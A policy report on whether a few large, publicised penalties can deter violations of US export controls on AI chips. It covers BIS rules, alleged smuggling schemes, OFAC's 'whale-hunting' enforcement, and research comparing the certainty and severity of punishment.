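# Whether a few large penalties can deter violations of AI compute controls when detection is rare

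## How AI chip controls work and how violations are punished

United States export controls require companies to get a government licence before sending the most powerful AI chips to China and certain other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. It has few officers, and since 2025 it has relied increasingly on a small number of very large, well-publicised penalties. In *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, his testimony to Congress as head of export enforcement at BIS, Peters (2026) called the agency's resources "spread thin" and said that it had adapted by concentrating on the areas where enforcement would deter most. The agency hopes that punishing one company will deter many others, even if it catches only some violators.

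### The chips and the destinations

AI chips do the large amounts of parallel arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. The American company Nvidia designs the best-known ones, and its rival AMD designs comparable chips. BIS classifies chips mainly by total processing performance, a score that combines how many calculations a chip can do each second with the numerical precision of those calculations. It also uses memory bandwidth, the speed at which the chip exchanges data with its memory. The most powerful chips fall under number 3A090 on the government's list of controlled goods, and computers that contain them fall under 4A090, so shipping the chips inside servers does not avoid the controls.

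The controls date from 7 October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security released a rule covering advanced computing chips and semiconductor manufacturing equipment, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). China is the main target. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the aim as limiting Chinese companies' access to the computing power needed for the most advanced AI models, for both military and civilian purposes. Formally, the strictest treatment covers Macau and every country under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

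The licence requirement depends on the buyer's parent company as well as the destination country. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to ship advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary, even if the subsidiary is in a third country. Exporters had become unsure whether this rule still applied, and BIS confirmed in guidance on 31 May 2026 that it did, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains.

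For several years the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviewed applications to sell such chips to China under a "presumption of denial", meaning that applicants should expect refusal. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed this policy in January for a middle band of chips, those with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X fall in that band. BIS now decides these applications case by case. The exporter must certify that the sales will not delay American orders and that shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test the chips before they leave, and the buyer must screen its own customers so that forbidden parties cannot use the chips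 over the internet. Anything stronger still faces the presumption of denial. So does an H200 bound for a Chinese company's subsidiary in another country, such as Malaysia, even though the same chip sent directly to a buyer in China would qualify for case-by-case review.

This partial opening does not make enforcement easier. Every licence comes with conditions that a buyer can break, and another Morrison Foerster article, *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, points out that monitoring more licensed trade will take more resources.

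The rules have also changed direction more than once. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for chips. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the scheme, but did not formally withdraw most of it until November 2026. The November rule also extended the controls to some remote use of chips in foreign data centres and to five countries that BIS regards as diversion risks. Morrison Foerster says that between the two announcements it was unclear which parts of the old rule still applied. This uncertainty weakens deterrence, because a company has little reason to fear the penalty for breaking a rule if it cannot tell whether the rule still applies.

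Since September 2026, US officials have used "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, which may confuse people reading the original documents. The "super intelligence (SI) chips" in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) are what officials previously called AI chips.

### From the designer to the data centre

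Several companies handle a chip before anyone uses it. Nvidia or AMD designs it, a contract factory fabricates it, and a packaging company assembles and tests it. A server maker, such as the American firm Super Micro, builds it into a server, typically alongside other chips. Distributors and resellers may buy and sell the server before it reaches a data-centre operator, which installs it and either uses it or rents out its computing power to remote customers. Intermediaries are the lawful companies along this route, such as server makers, distributors and data-centre operators.

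Smugglers exploit the length of the chain, usually through diversion, which means buying chips for a permitted destination and sending them on to a forbidden one. Morrison Foerster summarises several American prosecutions that show how this works, though much of what follows is still allegation.

- In the case of ALX Solutions, a small Californian company, prosecutors say that two Chinese nationals routed chips through freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia. They had formed the company 20 days after BIS began to require licences for the chips in question.
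- Prosecutors say that four people living in the United States bought chips through Janford Realtor, a Florida front company with no real role in the chip industry, and drew up fake contracts naming end users in Malaysia and Thailand.
- In Operation Gatekeeper, which the Justice Department announced in December 2025, the alleged network exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of chips. It used straw purchasers, who buy on behalf of someone they do not name, and had the goods sent to warehouses inside the United States. Workers there replaced the manufacturer's labels with those of an invented brand and described the chips on the paperwork as "adapters".

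In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people, including a co-founder and board member of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of the company's servers to China through cut-out companies in Southeast Asia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 calls it the largest semiconductor smuggling case ever.

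In each of these schemes, somebody sold chips to a buyer who lied about the purchase. The seller seldom sees where the goods end up, so it has to judge the buyer by what BIS calls red flags, such as a customer with no history in computing, a payment from a company not named on the order, or a data centre without the power or cooling to run what it has bought. How carefully a seller checks for these signs depends partly on what it stands to lose by ignoring them.

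### Who enforces the rules

BIS handles civil cases, and the Justice Department handles criminal ones, which require evidence that the violator acted knowingly or wilfully. The two often work on the same case at once, as with Megaspeed, a Singaporean company under investigation for possible diversion of chips. According to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) on 16 November, Commerce opened the investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company the next month. BIS agents then inspected Megaspeed's premises with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive, after which the Justice Department took the lead on the criminal side. The departments still described the case as an investigation about two years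 after Commerce first became suspicious. They also reported that prosecutors under the current administration have charged 17 defendants in six separate semiconductor-smuggling investigations.

This report later draws comparisons with a third agency, the Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which enforces economic sanctions and has a much longer record of very large fines.

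AI chips are only part of what BIS polices. Its convictions in fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025) include cases about firearms smuggled to Mexico and aircraft parts sent to Venezuela. That year its staff also completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries. These are inspections to confirm that a foreign buyer is genuine or that goods have gone where the exporter declared. All but 54 took place after shipment. The enforcement arm had $87 million to spend that year, according to Peters. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that Congress has since added $44 million to the BIS budget for enforcement and the protection of sensitive technology, and that the agency has asked for another $215 million for fiscal year 2027. If Congress grants the request, the enforcement team would more than double.

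### What a violator faces

The most common sanction that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) itself can impose on a company is a civil fine. The maximum is $374,474 per violation or twice the transaction value (the price of the goods unlawfully exported), whichever is greater, according to the BIS *Penalties* page. The dollar figure normally rises with inflation each January, but it did not change in 2026. Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* (2026) explains that a government shutdown prevented statisticians from publishing the October 2025 price index used for the adjustment, so the White House budget office told agencies to keep the 2025 amounts.

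For AI chips, the maximum civil fine is usually twice the value of the shipment, because that exceeds $374,474 for any shipment worth more than about $187,000. BIS usually settles for less, but in February 2026 it charged the maximum to Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-manufacturing equipment. The company had moved some assembly and testing to South Korea after BIS put one of its customers on the Entity List, the register of foreign parties to which controlled goods may not go without a licence. Its compliance staff applied the wrong legal test and concluded that machines finished in Korea fell outside the American rules. BIS fined the company about $252 million, exactly twice the value of the sales, according to Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update*. A civil fine of this size can follow from a legal misjudgement, without a criminal conviction.

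For each criminal violation, a court can impose up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million, and can order the forfeiture of money or goods connected with the crime. Companies cannot be imprisoned, and a $1 million fine is small for a large company, so the threat of criminal prosecution mostly affects executives and the people who run small smuggling firms.

BIS can also issue a denial order, which bars a person or company from taking part in any transaction subject to US export rules and makes it unlawful for anyone else to take part in an export transaction with them. To stop a violation that is under way or imminent, BIS can issue a temporary order without hearing the other side, for up to 180 days at a time. After a conviction for certain crimes, it can deny export privileges for up to ten years, and it issued 29 such orders in fiscal year 2025. It can also suspend an order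 on conditions, so that the ban takes effect only if the company breaks them. Applied Materials received a suspended order and audit requirements along with its fine. For a manufacturer that sells most of its products abroad, an order in force could cost far more than twice the value of one sale. That also makes the threat hard to carry out against a company the American chip industry depends on.

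BIS and the Justice Department treat voluntary self-disclosure, in which a company reports itself, as a reason for leniency. In June 2026, the German engineering group Bosch paid BIS about $36 million in a case over goods supplied to the Chinese company Huawei. The Justice Department declined to pursue charges, citing Bosch's disclosure and cooperation.

Officials consider the present ceilings too low. Peters told Congress that the fines were not enough to deter bad actors and contrasted them with the law on arms exports, which allows about $1.2 million per violation. Keith Self's bill would raise the maximum to $1.2 million or four times the transaction value (Keith Self's office, *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement of U.S. Export Control*, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 44 to 0 on 22 April 2026 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Foreign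 Affairs Markup Summary*, 2026). Senators Andy Kim and John Kennedy have introduced a matching bill (John Kennedy's office, *Kennedy, Kim introduce bipartisan bill to strengthen penalties for illegal exports*).

### How a penalty is supposed to deter

Discussions of deterrence distinguish the certainty of punishment (how likely a violator is to be caught) from its severity (how heavy the punishment is if caught). The expected penalty is the chance of punishment multiplied by its size, so a company with a 5% chance of paying a $10 million fine has an expected penalty of $500,000.

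For an unlawful sale worth $5 million, the largest civil fine BIS can impose is $10 million, or twice the price. If the chance of punishment is 5%, the expected fine is 10% of the price, so a seller who earns more than that on the sale still profits on average, leaving aside prison and denial orders. Raising the ceiling to four times the transaction value would raise the expected fine to 20% of the price, and so would keeping the present ceiling and doubling the chance of punishment to 10%. The two reforms are equivalent on paper, but the heavier fine would cost the government much less because it requires no additional staff. Much of the disagreement is about whether companies and smugglers respond to both in the same way in practice.

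Congress has so far pursued both higher fines and more certain punishment. The House committee approved the higher fines in the same session as bills to station more export control officers abroad and to reward whistleblowers.

Specific deterrence is a penalty's effect on the party that pays it, and general deterrence is its effect on everyone else. A spillover occurs when a penalty on one firm changes the conduct of firms that BIS has not punished. An exemplary penalty is one that an agency makes large and public mainly to deter others. Civil fines for export violations are already concentrated in large, public cases. In fiscal year 2025, BIS completed 53 administrative enforcement actions and imposed about $108 million in civil penalties. Of that, $95 million came from one case against Cadence Design Systems, an American maker of chip-design software that had sold to Chinese parties on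 the Entity List. The other 52 actions brought in an average of roughly $250,000 each.

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have adopted laws that place duties on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Regulators in these jurisdictions will also have to decide how far a few large penalties can replace close inspection.

Supporters of large penalties argue that a few heavy, well-publicised punishments can make the chip rules credible even when officials catch few violators, because every other company must then consider the risk of a ruinous loss. Critics reply that violators respond mainly to the likelihood of being caught, so the government would do better to put its effort into officers, inspections and informants. Others would aim the penalties at intermediaries, which are lawful businesses with assets and reputations to lose and which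 handle the chips before smugglers can take them across a border.

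## The case for a few very large penalties

The economic case for large penalties goes back to a 1968 article by the economist Gary Becker, later reprinted as *Crime and Punishment* (1974). Becker argued that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and money in some other way. In his view, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but different costs and benefits. This fits a company deciding whether to fill a profitable order from a buyer it has reason to doubt, though it may be a poor description of someone who kills in a rage.

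### How a higher fine can replace detection

Call the seller's gain from an unlawful sale g, the chance that the authorities catch and punish the seller p, and the fine F. In Becker's model a convicted offender keeps the gain and pays the fine, so the seller ends up with g − F if convicted and with g otherwise. Weighting each outcome by its chance gives the average result:

p × (g − F) + (1 − p) × g = g − p × F

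A risk-neutral seller, meaning one who cares only about the average result and not about how widely the outcomes vary, makes the sale whenever this figure is above zero. The sale stops paying once p × F exceeds g. Dividing both sides by p gives the size of fine that deters:

F > g / p

For a sale that would earn the seller $10 million, the required fine grows quickly as the chance of punishment falls.

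| Chance of punishment (p) | The fine must exceed | Multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $20 million | 2 |
| 10% | $100 million | 10 |
| 1% | $1 billion | 100 |

If a court also confiscates the $10 million gain, each fine in the table can be $10 million smaller, which halves the first fine but barely changes the last.

The formula also shows how a government can save money. An agency that catches one violator in ten and fines those it catches $100 million each imposes an expected penalty of $10 million. So does an agency that catches one in a hundred and fines them $1 billion each. Risk-neutral sellers would respond to both in the same way, but the second agency needs far fewer investigators. Investigators use up public money, whereas a fine only moves money from the offender to the government. Becker concluded that if offenders cared only about the product of p and F, the cheapest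 policy would be to let the chance of conviction fall close to zero and raise the fine to match. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, their survey of later research, state that if the government can choose how much to spend on detection and offenders are risk-neutral, the best fine is the largest one possible.

Polinsky and Shavell also show that when the chance of punishment, p, is fixed, the best fine is the harm done, rather than the gain, divided by p. A fine of that size lets people break a rule when doing so benefits them more than it harms everyone else. But US officials want to stop unlicensed sales of AI chips to China altogether, so the fine has to exceed the seller's gain.

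Becker thought his argument also explained why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries tended to punish criminals severely but catch few of them. Police, judges and juries are a visible expense, and a government that replaces them with harsher sentences appears to lose nothing. He expected this to create constant political pressure for low police budgets and heavy punishments.

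### Limits that the economists drew

In the simplest version of the theory, the best fine takes the offender's entire wealth, which is the most anyone can pay. *A Note on Optimal Fines When Wealth Varies Among Individuals* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1991) showed that when some offenders are richer than others, the best fine is generally below what the richest could pay, and may be below what most could pay.

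For chip smuggling, the bigger difficulty is with offenders who have little to lose. A front company that earns $10 million from a sale and owns $15 million in total, including that $10 million, can lose at most $15 million, however large the fine. No fine would deter it unless the chance of punishment exceeded two-thirds. The owners can also move the money first, and Polinsky and Shavell list transfers to relatives, related companies and offshore accounts among the usual methods. They conclude that the government needs the threat of prison where offenders are hard to catch and have few assets. Very large fines therefore mainly influence established companies.

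The law also caps BIS fines at twice the transaction value, so the $1 billion fine in the table would require a sale of at least $500 million.

The effect of a large fine also depends on the offender's attitude to risk. A risk-averse company would rather lose $1 million for certain than face a 1% chance of losing $100 million. Becker showed that for such a company, a given percentage increase in the fine deters more than the same percentage increase in the chance of punishment. For someone who enjoys a gamble, increasing the chance of punishment deters more. Large companies with shareholders and lenders to reassure are probably risk-averse, while professional smugglers may well enjoy a gamble. If so, heavy fines will deter a server maker more than the smuggler trying to deceive it.

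Polinsky and Shavell draw a different lesson from risk aversion. A very large fine burdens people with so much risk that the best fine may be well below the maximum. This argument is stronger for honest companies than for smugglers, because regulators make mistakes and rules can be unclear. Polinsky and Shavell note that the fear of a mistaken penalty discourages useful activity and gives firms a motive to take excessive precautions. Something similar happened after the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran, when humanitarian organisations protested to European authorities that banks were refusing to process payments for relief work (Portela 2021, *Article Review 147*). Chip sellers who fear a ruinous fine could likewise turn away lawful customers in Malaysia or Singapore.

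Very large penalties can also weaken marginal deterrence, the incentive for someone who has decided to break the law to commit a smaller offence instead of a larger one. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a kidnapper deciding whether to kill the victim. If kidnapping alone brings the maximum sentence, the threat of punishment gives the kidnapper no reason to spare the victim. Similarly, if the penalty for smuggling ten chips were as heavy as the penalty for smuggling ten thousand, it would give a smuggler no reason to stop at ten. The BIS ceiling avoids part of this problem because it rises with the price of the goods. But an agency that always charged the maximum could not punish a seller more for also forging documents or lying to inspectors.

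Very heavy penalties can also be harder to impose. Becker noted that judges and juries may refuse to convict if the punishment seems excessive, so raising the penalty can lower the chance of conviction. Polinsky and Shavell add that people may think it unfair to punish a few violators when others escaped through luck. Defenders of exemplary penalties have to accept this unfairness, because their approach depends on punishing only a few of the companies that break the rules.

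Despite these limits, large fines still appeal to an agency with little money. Polinsky and Shavell also note in their survey that people act on the chance of punishment they perceive, which can differ from the real one. An agency that cannot afford to catch more violators may therefore still be able to make companies believe that it will.

### Why a vivid case might count for more than its odds

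The political scientists Bryan Early and Keith Preble studied how OFAC, the Treasury agency that enforces sanctions, punishes violators. They distinguish a "fishing strategy" of many small fines from a "whale-hunting strategy" of a few very large ones, and they consider whale hunting more efficient for a government. Olson (2026) explains in *How the U.S. Secures Broad Compliance with Little Action* that they attribute its effectiveness to two mental shortcuts, availability bias and probability neglect.

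Availability bias is the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Suppose a company's compliance officer wants to know how likely BIS is to catch an unlawful sale. Nobody publishes a reliable figure, so the officer considers instead whether any company has recently been punished for one. A record fine against a famous company comes to mind immediately because newspapers and trade lawyers wrote about it at length, while fifty small settlements are easily forgotten. The officer therefore concludes that punishment is fairly common, even if it is rare, which means the fine has raised the perceived value of p in Becker's formula.

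Under probability neglect, by contrast, people who fear an outcome focus on how bad it would be and give little thought to how likely it is. An executive who pictures the company paying $250 million and losing its chief executive will want to avoid that whether the odds are one in twenty or one in a thousand. The perceived value of p need not rise, because the executive is reacting to F alone.

Suppose a sale would earn $10 million and the fine for it would be $250 million. The fine deters a risk-neutral seller only if the seller puts the chance of punishment above 4% ($10 million divided by $250 million). If the true chance is 1%, the expected penalty is $2.5 million, and a seller who knew the odds would go ahead. If a recent case leads the seller to put the chance at 5%, the penalty it expects rises to $12.5 million and it declines the sale. A seller prone to probability neglect would decline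 without doing the calculation. In either case, the enforcement agency spends nothing extra on detection.

There is good reason to expect compliance staff in particular to respond like this, because they usually gain little from any one sale but will have to answer for a penalty if one follows. For them the g in the formula is close to zero, so even a small perceived risk is enough to deter them. They also have to persuade colleagues who do gain from sales. An officer who wants to block an order, or to get money for better customer checks, will find it easier to show the board a named company and a published penalty than an estimate of BIS's detection rate. Polinsky and Shavell similarly argue that a firm that expects to pay for the harm its employees do has a reason to supervise them properly.

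This reasoning is weak because compliance staff do not always make the decisions. In the alleged Super Micro scheme, one of the accused sat on the company's board. Other mental shortcuts can encourage risk-taking. Jolls (2024) mentions optimism bias, the tendency to underestimate one's own exposure to harm, as a reason why workers may accept dangerous jobs without enough extra pay. An executive might likewise remember a huge fine but assume that only careless companies get caught.

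Olson also describes a study by Preble and Early that examined whether OFAC chooses its penalties with publicity in mind. They compared the fines on 207 firms and found that the highest-profile American firms paid about six times as much as the lowest-profile ones. Among foreign firms, the highest-profile paid about 18 times as much. They also found that OFAC's $4.14 million fine on Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's holding company, produced more than a hundred news reports, while its larger fine of $5.86 million on the little-known Generali Global Assistance produced seven.

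These results fit the idea that OFAC makes examples of famous companies, although bigger companies may also commit bigger violations. Two cases are too few to show much about news coverage in general. More importantly, as Olson points out, the study did not test whether other companies changed their behaviour after seeing the fines. Preble and Early inferred this effect from the two mental shortcuts.

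### OFAC's move from fishing to whale hunting

OFAC has itself moved from many small penalties to a few large ones. *Deterrence and Disclosure* (2019), Early's commentary for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reports that OFAC took 153 enforcement actions against companies in 2003, with an average penalty of $22,858. In 2018 it took seven, with an average of $8,231,676. Multiplying the number of actions by the average penalty gives a total of about $3.5 million in 2003 and about $57.6 million in 2018, even though the number of cases fell by 95%.

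The endpoint is awkward, however, because Early and Preble regarded 2017 and 2018 as a retreat from whale hunting, and a single $53 million fine on the French bank Société Générale made up more than 90% of the 2018 total. Their comparison of two longer periods is a better guide to the change.

| OFAC enforcement | 2003–2008 | 2009–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per year | 90 | 20 |
| Average fine on US firms | $31,658 | $2,275,100 |
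| Average fine on foreign firms | $2,637,402 | $139 million |
| Share of actions against foreign firms | 4% | 20% |

Very large sanctions fines became possible in 2007, when Congress raised the maximum to $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. BIS uses the same structure today. Early and Preble's *Going Fishing versus Hunting Whales* (2020) traces the new law to a shift in American priorities from Cuba to Iran. Officials had previously spent much of their effort on small firms trading with Cuba. Afterwards they pursued large international banks, which were ideal targets because OFAC counts each forbidden transaction separately and a bank may process thousands. Portela thought the reasons for the change still needed a fuller explanation, but she accepted that it had transformed OFAC's standing. She wrote that companies around the world now fear the agency, which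 was not true fifteen years earlier. *Does Punishing Sanctions Busters Work* examines whether this fear reduced trade with sanctioned countries.

Large fines may also lead companies to report violations that the agency would never have found. Polinsky and Shavell's survey explains the mechanism. If the fine for a violation is $100 million and the chance of punishment is 10%, a company that says nothing faces an expected penalty of $10 million. The agency can offer a company that confesses a guaranteed fine of slightly less than that, and a risk-neutral company will accept. The agency loses almost no deterrence and saves the cost of an investigation. The larger the fine for concealment, the more attractive the offer becomes. In his CNAS commentary, Early called this a "virtuous cycle", in which a few heavy penalties encourage companies to report themselves, which frees investigators to work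 on deliberate violations.

Early and Preble (2021), in *The Past, Present, and Future of U.S. Sanctions Enforcement*, found that voluntary disclosures accounted for 32% of OFAC's cases under President Obama and 67% during President Trump's first term. We would expect such a rise if the large fines of the Obama years had frightened companies into confessing. Early and Preble also gave a less encouraging explanation: OFAC was losing experienced staff to corporate compliance jobs and may have relied on confessions because it could no longer find as many violations itself.

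They also found that very large fines are much harder to impose outside banking, because other companies rarely carry out thousands of separate forbidden transactions. The Berkshire Hathaway case involved 144 violations, and the fine of just over $4 million was trivial for a company with revenues of more than $254 billion. AI chips may be an exception, because a single order for AI servers can be so valuable that a maximum fine of twice the price is very large. For the $2.5 billion of servers in the alleged Super Micro scheme, the maximum would be about $5 billion.

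### BIS takes the same path

Penalties in export-control cases totaled about $324 million in calendar year 2025, up from about $16 million in 2024, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security.

| Penalties in BIS cases | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Civil penalties | $10 million | $108 million |
| Criminal fines, forfeitures and restitution | $6 million | $216 million |
| Total | $16 million | $324 million |

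The agency calls this an 18-fold increase, although the rise is about 20-fold when calculated from its rounded totals. It credits the administration's focus on strong enforcement and on "restoring the power of deterrence", whereas Peters stressed the agency's limited resources. In early 2026, the agency fined Applied Materials $252 million, more than twice its total civil penalties for 2025.

The comparison with 2024 probably exaggerates the change. BIS describes the Applied Materials fine as its second-largest stand-alone penalty, so it had imposed a larger one before, and 2024 may have been an unusually quiet year. The totals also include cases unrelated to chips, and the two largest recent civil penalties fell on companies that do not sell AI chips. A company that does sell them can learn more from the Cadence and Applied Materials cases about how heavily BIS will punish violations than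 about how likely it is to notice a diverted server.

OFAC's fines grew as its number of cases collapsed, whereas at BIS, indictments rose from 112 in 2024 to 162 in 2025, and the agency reports a major increase in enforcement staff in 2026. If companies do become more careful, it will be hard to tell whether they did so because of the size of the fines or the growing number of prosecutions.

### When the memory of a case fades

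If a big fine works because people remember it, its effect should weaken as they forget. Availability bias can even work against the enforcer. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2009), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, explain that people tend to act against a danger when examples come easily to mind, and that the bias can push them towards inaction when no examples do. A company that has not heard of a large export fine for several years might therefore underestimate the risk.

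Supporters of whale hunting answer that the agency has to keep producing cases. Early and Preble urged the incoming Biden administration in 2021 to make blockbuster cases a priority again, because each one reminds companies of the rules and discourages deliberate violations. On this view, a few cases are enough if they come regularly and involve well-known companies. Early's commentary for CNAS also suggests that big penalties lead companies to invest in compliance. Customer-screening software, trained staff and written procedures can remain in place after publicity about a penalty fades, although a company that no longer feels at risk may eventually cut their funding.

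OFAC's big cases can come irregularly. After President Trump's first two years in office, Early and Preble calculated that OFAC's average fines were 71% lower than under President Obama. By the end of his term they were only 15% lower, largely because OFAC had fined two banks, UniCredit and Standard Chartered, more than $600 million each.

Finding cases of that size takes investigators, so the strategy still needs some detection. Early and Preble recommended that the Biden administration give OFAC more resources and have it open more investigations of its own, instead of waiting for companies to report their own violations. They warned that potential violators will change their calculations "if they do not think U.S. regulators have the resources to catch them".

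## The case for catching more violators instead

Early and Preble concede part of the main objection to exemplary penalties when they advise giving OFAC more investigators. The objection is that such penalties cannot replace a real chance of capture. In the eighteenth century the Italian jurist Cesare Beccaria argued that a moderate punishment that offenders are sure to receive makes a stronger impression than a cruel one that they may escape. Daniel Nagin, who teaches public policy at Carnegie Mellon University, accepts a narrower version of this claim in *Deterrence*, a survey of modern research. He concludes that the certainty of apprehension deters crime, while harsher punishment adds little. Apprehension here means being caught, whatever happens afterwards.

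Detecting a violation is only the first of several steps. The authorities must then bring charges, prove them and impose a penalty. In Becker's model, the probability of punishment, p, is the product of the chances at every step. If officials notice 10% of unlawful sales, bring charges in half of those cases and win 80% of the time, p is 4%. In the model, a given percentage improvement at any step raises the expected penalty by the same amount. Nagin sees no reason to assume that offenders react equally to each step, and almost all the evidence he reviews concerns detection. That evidence therefore supports finding more violations, but gives no particular support to automatically punishing every violator officials find.

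### The evidence from street crime

Cities with more crime tend to hire more police, so simply comparing cities can make police look useless or even harmful. The more convincing studies look at sudden changes in policing that had nothing to do with the crime rate. In September 1944 the German army occupying Denmark arrested the country's entire police force, and robbery and other street crimes rose sharply. In Washington, D.C., the terrorism alert rose from yellow to orange four times between March 2002 and July 2003. Police presence reportedly rose by half during those alerts, and crime around the Mall fell. In a randomised experiment, police roughly doubled their patrols at some of the places with the most crime, and calls about crime fell by 6% to 13% compared with similar places that got no extra patrols.

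Nagin's evidence on longer sentences is much less encouraging. In Florida, offenders face much harsher treatment once they turn 18 and enter the adult courts, but Lee and McCrary found no clear drop in offending at that age. Raphael and Ludwig found no apparent effect from a programme in Richmond, Virginia, that sent felons who committed gun crimes to federal court for much longer sentences. A study of California's "three strikes" law did find an effect. People with two serious convictions, who faced 25 years or more for a third, had arrest rates about 20% lower than comparable people with one. But its estimates suggest that the extra imprisonment probably cost far more than the crimes it prevented would have.

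One experiment shows that severity still matters. Courts collecting unpaid fines found that the threat of imminent jail, even for a short stay, was a powerful incentive to pay. Nagin infers that the first increments of punishment deter and that each further increase adds less.

This qualification matters for chip controls because the research mostly concerns lengthening sentences that were already long. A fine of twice the price of the goods may not be as severe. For a seller with a 60% profit margin and a small chance of being caught, it could be closer to a short jail term, where an increase still has some effect. Nagin's findings therefore do not show that raising the BIS ceiling would be pointless.

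### Why a heavier penalty may add little

Nagin argues that harsher punishment deters weakly because much of what offenders lose comes from other people's reactions. An arrest can end a job or a marriage or damage a reputation before any court has passed sentence, and these losses may exceed the official punishment. Becker's formula can be extended to include them. If S is the loss of standing that follows exposure, the expected cost of a violation becomes p × (S + F). Suppose a company has a 5% chance of being exposed by officials, in which case it would lose $50 million of business and pay a $10 million fine. Its expected cost is $3 million. Doubling the fine raises that to $3.5 million, while doubling the chance of exposure raises it to $6 million.

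The two reforms that looked equivalent in the simple model therefore have very different effects on a company with a reputation to protect. Their effects are nearly the same again when the fine is much larger than the loss of standing, S, as it may be in a case like Applied Materials. For a front company that its owners plan to abandon, S is zero and the original formula applies.

Three other explanations are common in discussions of deterrence, and they apply to chip companies to different degrees. The first is that people give less weight to penalties further in the future. If a smuggler gives each future year 10% less weight than the year before it, a 10-year sentence feels like about 6.5 years and a 20-year sentence like 8.8, so doubling the sentence adds only about 35% to its felt weight. This is a good reason to doubt that longer prison terms would do much. It does not apply to fines,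 because a company pays a fine all at once and doubling it doubles the loss. At the same discount rate, a fine that arrives five years after the sale has 59% of the weight of an immediate one, but this delay weakens a larger fine and a more likely fine equally, and the remedy is to finish cases faster.

A more serious problem for large fines is that executives may underestimate their chance of being punished. If an executive thinks the chance is one in a thousand when it is really one in twenty, a $250 million fine has a perceived expected cost of $250,000, and doubling the fine adds only another $250,000. But extra detection helps only if the executive notices it. An inspection of the executive's own warehouse is hard to dismiss, while an increase in inspections elsewhere may be as easy to ignore as a fine on another company.

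People cannot respond to a penalty they do not know about. Nagin describes a study by Hjalmarsson, who found that young American men raised their estimate of their chance of going to jail for car theft by only 5.2 percentage points when they legally became adults. Hjalmarsson found no convincing evidence that they changed their behaviour. This argument is weak for established companies, because they employ export lawyers and law firms write up each large BIS settlement within days.

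### Whether the findings apply to companies

The Danish case is a reason for caution in applying this research to business, because fraud increased less than robbery did when the police disappeared. A patrol officer deters robbers by standing nearby, but cannot spot a false end-user certificate that way.

Nagin distinguishes between police catching offenders after a crime and police acting as "sentinels", whose presence persuades people not to commit one. He thinks most of the deterrence comes from sentinels, and he doubts that better investigation does much to raise the chance of capture. BIS mostly works like the police who catch offenders afterward, since nearly all its end-use checks take place after the goods have shipped. These checks can still deter buyers from diverting chips, but only if visits are frequent enough for buyers to expect one.

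Research on corporate offending gives more direct evidence, though its quality is poor. Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014), in *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, searched for studies of how laws, punishments and regulators affect offending by companies and their staff. They found 265 eligible studies, on subjects including pollution, workplace safety, financial offences and price-fixing, but many did not report enough data to calculate an effect.

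The review groups studies by type of intervention. "Punitive sanctions" are formal punishments such as fines, prosecutions and jail. "Regulatory policy" covers routine procedures that make discovery more likely, such as inspections, larger agency budgets and more staff, so it is the category closest to the certainty of being caught. Another group of studies measured several interventions together.

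The table gives the average results for companies, from studies that compared different firms instead of following the same firms over time. Positive numbers mean less offending. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means a perfect one. A group difference is the gap between the average company that experienced the intervention and the average one that did not, measured in standard deviations, which describe how much companies normally vary. A result is not statistically significant if its 95% interval includes zero.

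| Intervention | Measure | Effects averaged | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punitive sanctions | Correlation | 10 | 0.083 | −0.02 to 0.18 |
| Punitive sanctions | Group difference | 5 | 0.204 | −1.10 to 1.50 |
| Regulatory policy | Correlation | 18 | −0.061 | −0.18 to 0.06 |
| Regulatory policy | Group difference | 8 | 0.871 | 0.44 to 1.30 |
| Several together | Correlation | 6 | 0.114 | 0.01 to 0.22 |

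Punishment alone had no significant effect on companies by either measure. Inspections and similar policies had a large effect in one set of studies and a slightly harmful, non-significant one in the other. Only combinations of policies produced a consistent benefit, and it was small. Their correlation of 0.114 accounts for little more than 1% of the variation in offending between companies. The few studies that followed companies over time found no significant effect from punishment or regulatory policy.

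These numbers support detection less strongly than its advocates sometimes claim. The results for punishment (0.083) and combinations (0.114) are close, and their intervals overlap almost completely. Although one is statistically significant and the other narrowly misses, the data do not show that combinations work better than punishment. The review's punishment category also included both studies of how likely prosecution was and studies of the size of fines, so its result cannot show which of the two had failed.

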